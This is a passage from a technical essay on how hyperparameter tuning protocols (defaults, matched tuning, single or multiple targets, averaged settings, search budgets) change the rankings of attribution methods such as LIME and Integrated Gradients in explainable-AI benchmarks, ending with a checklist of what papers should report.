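Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, trained two networks to recognise which decade a global temperature map came from, and scored the attribution maps on ten metrics. They took the settings from earlier papers, except for NoiseGrad and FusionGrad, which average the maps from many copies of the network, each with random noise added to its weights. For these two methods, they limited the noise so that the network lost at most 5 per cent of its accuracy.

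The table compares this approach with four benchmarks from earlier sections. Precision, in the first row, is the share of the k top-scoring pixels that fall inside the mask, where k is the number of pixels in the mask.

| Benchmark | How the settings were chosen | Trials per method | Scoring metrics | Tuned on a scoring metric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, *XAI-TRIS* | Library defaults in general, with a reference input of zero | None | Precision, EMD, importance mass accuracy | No |
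| Karagoz and colleagues | Library defaults | None | Five mask metrics, four of them used for ranking | No |
| Bommer and colleagues | Values from earlier papers, plus the accuracy limit for two methods | Not stated | Ten metrics of five kinds | No |
| *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* | By eye, on five examples per dataset | Not stated | 20 metrics of three kinds | No |
| Gjølbye and colleagues | Search for the lowest EMD | 200 | EMD and IME, with MSE in an appendix | On EMD only |

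Choosing parameter values by eye is meant to keep the benchmark from favouring any of its own metrics, but it can put one method at a serious disadvantage. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, which chose values this way, used ten altered inputs per explanation for LIME and KernelSHAP, but 40 samples for GradientShap on images. Ten altered images cannot determine the coefficients of a linear fit with more than ten patches. If the images had more patches than that, LIME's last place for faithfulness on images may be due more to the sample count than to the method itself.

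The benchmark checked its settings by trying three combinations each for GradientShap, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift on ImageNet, and found few significant changes in the scores. The main exception was the noise in GradientShap, which made the maps less complex and more robust. This is weak support for the rest of the ranking, because the check left out LIME and KernelSHAP, which depend most on their settings, and tested for changes in scores rather than ranks.

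The paper also describes the procedure inconsistently. According to the main text, the authors tuned the methods for each dataset, but an appendix says they used one set of values for all images, one for all volumes and one for all point clouds, because the values transferred well between datasets.

### Who wins under each protocol

In the six-pixel example, method A could produce map P, which marks both informative pixels but has a haze over the background, or map Q, which marks one informative pixel and nothing else. Method B had no settings to tune, and its map scored 0.120 on both EMD and MSE and 0.300 on IME. The next table shows the winner on each metric under the protocols a designer could choose.

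| Protocol | EMD | MSE | IME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults, if A's default gives P | B | A | B |
| Defaults, if A's default gives Q | A | B | A |
| Matched tuning | A | A | A |
| EMD as the only target | A | B | A |
| MSE as the only target | B | A | B |
| Deletion as the target, if the model uses pixels 3 and 4 | B | A | B |
| Deletion as the target, if the model uses only pixel 3 | A | B | A |
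| Ranks averaged over A's two values | Tie | Tie | Tie |

### Default settings for every method

Comparing methods at their default settings takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, since a reader needs only the name and version of the library. It also shows which method gives the best maps to someone who installs the software and changes nothing, as many users will.

Comparing methods at their default settings doesn't show which is best, because a default may suit one dataset and fail on the next, as KernelSHAP's 25 samples did. In the example, the library's author decides the winner by choosing P or Q as the default. The same default can also mean different things in different datasets. For fairness, Bommer and colleagues used all-zero maps as the reference input for both Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP. They had standardised the temperatures at each point on the globe, so zero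 meant the average temperature there, whereas in a photograph with brightness values from 0 to 1, zero means black.

Default settings are least fair when only some of the methods use them. On the EXACT platform, Clark and colleagues fill the leaderboard with published results for popular methods, and the results from *XAI-TRIS* mostly come from default settings. Someone who submits a new method can download the training images, the validation images and the trained network, and tune the method for as long as they like. The platform withholds the test images and the ground truth, but the shapes never move in the linear and XOR tasks, so anyone who has read about the benchmark can work out the mask. A new method could therefore beat LIME on this leaderboard only because it was tuned. The platform could prevent this by running a tuned version of each established method alongside the default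 one.

### Matched tuning for each metric

Matched tuning ensures that no method loses on a metric because it was tuned for a different one. The protocol suits a reader who cares about a single metric, such as the hospital engineer who wants a low IME.

Matched tuning can mislead anyone who cares about two metrics. With it, method A wins all three columns, but it needs map Q for EMD and map P for MSE. The table combines scores from both maps, while a user has to pick one. With either map, B is better on one of those two metrics.

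Matched tuning also fails for metrics on which a useless map can score well. For example, tuning only on a robustness metric would push each method towards maps that ignore the input, like the unchanging central bump. IME has a milder form of this problem because it doesn't penalise omissions. A designer should use matched tuning only for metrics on which a very good score requires a good map, and report the other metrics for configurations tuned on something else.

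### One target, with every metric reported

Gjølbye and colleagues tune for EMD and report both EMD and IME for the resulting configuration. When results are reported this way, each row of the table describes a configuration that a user could run, and readers can see how much worse it scores on the metrics it wasn't tuned for.

Tuning for one metric can worsen a method's score on others, and only tunable methods face this disadvantage. When A is tuned for EMD, it loses to B on MSE by 0.047, although another of its settings would have won by 0.013. The columns for metrics other than the tuning target therefore favour the plain gradient over LIME. Authors can reduce this bias by marking the column that matches the target and explaining why they chose it.

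A designer could use a sum of metrics as the single target instead. In the example, the sum of EMD and MSE is 0.240 for P and 0.267 for Q, so the search picks P. B's sum is also 0.240, an exact tie. This result depends on the units, however. Bommer and colleagues put their metrics on a common scale with a skill score, borrowed from weather forecasting, which measures improvement over a random map. For a metric whose perfect score is zero, it is

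$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{q}{q_r}$$

where $q$ is the method's score and $q_r$ the score of the random map. In the example, a flat map can play the part of the random one, with an EMD of 0.200 and an MSE of 0.667.

| Map | EMD skill | MSE skill | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (method A) | 0.33 | 0.84 | 1.17 |
| Q (method A) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| R (method B) | 0.40 | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The search now picks Q, and A wins. Only the units have changed, so a paper that tunes for a combined score should state how each part is scaled.

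### Every target against every metric

The most informative protocol is to tune each method separately for each target and score every tuned configuration on every metric. If the results are tabulated with one row per target, each row is what a benchmark with a single target would have published. Gjølbye and colleagues do this with two targets in an appendix experiment.

Skill scores also help when comparing A's penalties across metrics. In raw units, the penalty is larger on MSE (0.060) than on EMD (0.033). As a share of the flat map's score, it is larger on EMD (0.17) than on MSE (0.09). The second comparison is more meaningful because raw differences in MSE and EMD have no common unit.

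The computing time required is a serious objection. One search by Gjølbye and colleagues on the larger *XAI-TRIS* images could require $200 \times 2{,}000 = 400{,}000$ maps. They repeated the search for six combinations of task and noise and for signal strengths from 0.1 to 0.9. If the strengths increased in steps of 0.1, each method and network would need up to 54 searches, which would take 27 to 54 days on one of their machines. Tuning to a second target would double that time.

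Most of the extra computation is avoidable if the designer draws the configurations at random in advance, because the same maps can then be used for every target. The program computes each map once, scores it on all the metrics, and picks the best configuration for each metric. MSE and IME take almost no time to compute compared with EMD. Random search may need more trials than an algorithm that learns from earlier results, but one search produces all the rows, and the candidates are the same for every target.

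The other objection is that the table has no overall winner. Counting cells would be a poor way to find one, because anyone could change the count by adding a metric that resembles an existing one. With EMD and MSE as targets and all three scoring metrics, A and B win three cells each. Adding IME as a third target selects Q again, but it gives A two more wins and B one more, which puts A ahead.

This protocol is still preferable for a research paper that claims one method is generally better than another. If the methods rank in the same order in every row, the claim doesn't depend on the tuning target. Otherwise, readers can find the row that matches their purpose. A leaderboard has to produce one ranking, so its organizers are better off announcing a single target in advance and publishing the default results beside the tuned ones.

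### A target outside the comparison

A designer might try to stay neutral by tuning on something the benchmark doesn't score. For example, Bommer and colleagues' accuracy limit keeps the noisy networks close to the one being explained, without directly rewarding a good result on any of the ten metrics. But they applied it to only two methods, and a maximum noise level doesn't determine the best level below it.

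An outside target can still favour one method. Suppose the designer in the six-pixel example tunes A for deletion, with a fill value of zero, and scores it against the mask. If the model adds up pixels 3 and 4, each with a value of 1, removing pixels in P's order gives outputs that total 1. Q ties pixel 4 with the background, so if ties break at random, its total averages 3. The search picks P for its lower total, and B wins on EMD and IME. If the model uses only pixel 3, Q's total is 0 and P's averages 0.5, so the search picks Q and A wins on both metrics.

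The choice between P and Q now depends on what the model uses, which is a good basis for choosing an explanation. The comparison still isn't neutral, because deletion agrees with MSE for one model and with EMD for the other. Tuning by eye has a similar bias because people tend to prefer clean maps. A benchmark that tunes by eye and then scores complexity may therefore reward the same quality twice.

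An outside target only prevents a method from gaining by fitting the quirks of the scoring metric. This matters most when the methods differ greatly in how many settings they have.

### Averages over all the settings

A benchmark could run each method under many settings and average its ranks, rather than picking one configuration. The Mean Resilience Rank does the same for the settings of a metric. Averaging over a method's settings rewards methods that work well without careful tuning, which is useful when users cannot tune.

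On every metric in the example, A ranks first with one of its values and second with the other, so the two methods tie. Averaging the scores breaks the tie. A has a better mean EMD (0.117) and mean IME (0.222) than B, but a worse mean MSE (0.137).

Either kind of average is only as good as the list of settings it covers. If A's setting had a third value that produced a flat map, A would lose to B with that value on all three metrics, and B would have the better average rank on each. Including that value would decide the comparison, even though no sensible user would choose it. A designer who uses this protocol should list only values that people actually use, such as those in published papers and library defaults.

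### How much searching each method gets

Any protocol that searches for settings also needs a budget for that search. Researchers who compare machine-learning models have studied this problem longer than those who compare attribution methods. In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues (2020) argue that a fair comparison must account for the effort of finding good settings. They tested optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, and found Adam the most practical choice, especially when the search budget was small.

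*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes reporting the expected best result as a function of the number of trials. On one text classification task, logistic regression beat a convolutional network for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network did better with larger budgets. Reporting only the final scores would have hidden this.

The curve requires no extra runs if the search was random. Let $v_1 \le v_2 \le \dots \le v_N$ be the validation scores from $N$ random trials, with lower scores better. The expected best score in $n$ trials is then

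$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{N-i+1}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{N-i}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

The bracket is the probability that the $i$-th best score is the lowest of $n$ random draws from the list.

Suppose only one in ten of method A's possible values produces Q, and the rest produce P. When A is tuned for EMD, its expected score after $n$ trials is $0.100 + 0.033 \times 0.9^n$. That is 0.130 after one trial, 0.122 after four, just under 0.120 after five and 0.104 after 20. B stays at 0.120, so B leads for up to four trials and A leads from the fifth. When A is tuned for MSE, it leads after one trial, with an expected score of 0.113, because nine in ten values produce P, the better map under MSE. The budget a method needs can therefore depend on the tuning target.

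On such a plot of real attribution methods, the plain gradient would be a flat line and Integrated Gradients would be nearly flat, while LIME and PatternLocal would start higher and fall. The crossing points would show how much searching a user has to do before the more flexible method does better. The designer should choose configurations on the validation images but plot their scores on the test images, because a long search can fit the validation set too closely, as Schneider and colleagues found for ordinary models.

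Gjølbye and colleagues could not apply the formula directly to their trials, because their search was not random. They would instead need to repeat the search several times and average the best score so far. The plateau they saw still suggests that 200 trials were enough for the target they used.

Methods given the same number of trials can still receive unequal tuning effort. LIME had one setting to search, so 200 evenly spaced trials would place its bandwidth values 0.15 apart. In the main version of PatternLocal, two bandwidths and a choice between two kernels affect the map. The same 200 trials would allow only ten values of each bandwidth for each kernel, spaced more than 3 apart. PatternLocal therefore had a coarser search but a larger space in which to find improvements, and it is not obvious which matters more. Trials also differ in running time. Integrated Gradients, for example,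 takes about twenty times as long with 200 steps as with 10.

Gjølbye and colleagues tuned LIME and PatternLocal independently, although PatternLocal starts from a LIME fit. The two may therefore have used different LIME bandwidths. Independent tuning is right for comparing each method at its best, but to measure what PatternLocal's extra step adds, they would also have to run PatternLocal with the bandwidth that the search chose for LIME.

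The range of the search can matter as much as its length. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, show that searching one range of settings can lead to the conclusion that one algorithm beats another, and searching a different range to the opposite conclusion. In the six-pixel example, a designer who left Q out of A's search space would conclude that B is better on EMD, however large the budget. For the brain scans, Gjølbye and colleagues raised the upper limit on the bandwidths of LIME and PatternLocal but do not give the new limit, so readers cannot judge whether the range was wide enough. If the chosen value lies at the edge of the range, the designer should widen the range and search again.

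### Tuning when there are no masks

Users without masks can keep the defaults, copy settings from a benchmark, or tune on a metric that needs only the model and the data.

Removal tests are the obvious candidates, and Kim and colleagues found that tuning for one of them also improved agreement with doctors' masks for most methods. However, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, cite earlier work that optimised for such a test and produced removal orders that changed the prediction as much as possible without reflecting how the model works. Tuning one bandwidth leaves much less room for this than optimising whole maps, so the risk grows with the number of settings.

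Removal tests also give the model images unlike its training data. An older remedy, ROAR, removes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset and retrains the model. If accuracy stays high, the map is judged to have missed something important. Cai and colleagues found this reasoning flawed because features with large negative scores rank last, so they survive the removal, and they often carry information about the class. Using Integrated Gradients, they removed 90 per cent of the features in three ways. Accuracy was more than 20 per cent higher when they kept the top-ranked tenth than when they removed features from the top. When they removed the features with the largest absolute scores first, accuracy was 6 per cent lower than with random removal, as one would expect of a map that finds the relevant features.

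They therefore recommend keeping only the top-ranked features and testing how well the model can still do the task. To save time, they retrain only the final classification layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, this is 100 times as fast as full retraining. At that rate, a search with 200 trials would take about as long as two full evaluations, so the test is feasible as a tuning target. Cai and colleagues present the test as a way to select methods, and note that the best settings vary with the type of data, the model and the number of features.

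Tuning on this test would not give the hospital engineer a low IME if the model relies on suppressors. In the two-feature model, keeping $x_1 = s + d$ and the suppressor $x_2 = d$ lets the model recover the signal $s$ exactly, whereas keeping $x_1$ and an irrelevant feature leaves the disturbance $d$ in. A map therefore scores better on the test if it ranks the suppressor above the irrelevant feature, but a mask metric counts both as background.

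A guide that takes less compute and needs only the trained model, like the one Wang and colleagues found for data attribution, would be very useful here. It would need testing against several metrics, though.

### Whether a score reached with masks predicts a user's result

A method tuned on a benchmark's masks may produce much worse maps for a user who has to choose settings without masks. Suppose LIME has an EMD of 0.12 with settings tuned on the benchmark's masks, 0.16 with settings copied from another dataset and 0.18 with its defaults, while the plain gradient always has 0.14 (invented figures). LIME would rank first on the benchmark, but a user without masks would get better maps from the gradient.

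A benchmark can measure this loss by tuning on one dataset and scoring on another. Gjølbye and colleagues, for example, could take the bandwidth chosen at one signal strength and score it at another without retuning. Moving settings from the tetromino images to the brain scans would be a harder test and closer to what a hospital would face. Müller and colleagues found differences even between networks trained on the same data, which is a reason to expect some loss.

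Even settings that transfer perfectly would only guarantee that the maps match a mask well. Karagoz and colleagues caution that a high score for this doesn't establish that a map is faithful to the model or useful to a person. If the engineer's scans contain artefacts that the benchmark lacks, the model may rely on them, and a method tuned to concentrate on lesions could hide that reliance.

### What a paper should report

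- The search space and chosen value for every setting, together with the settings left fixed, such as the reference input, the division into patches and the network layer.
- The tuning target and the reason for choosing it, with its exact formula, including how it scales the maps and treats negative scores.
- The search algorithm, the number of trials and the computing time for each method, with a curve of test score against budget.
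- Each method's score at its default settings, next to its tuned score.
- A table of tuning targets against scoring metrics, with standard errors for the differences between methods on the same images.
- The variation between repeated searches and between retrained networks.
- The result on at least one dataset whose masks played no part in the tuning.
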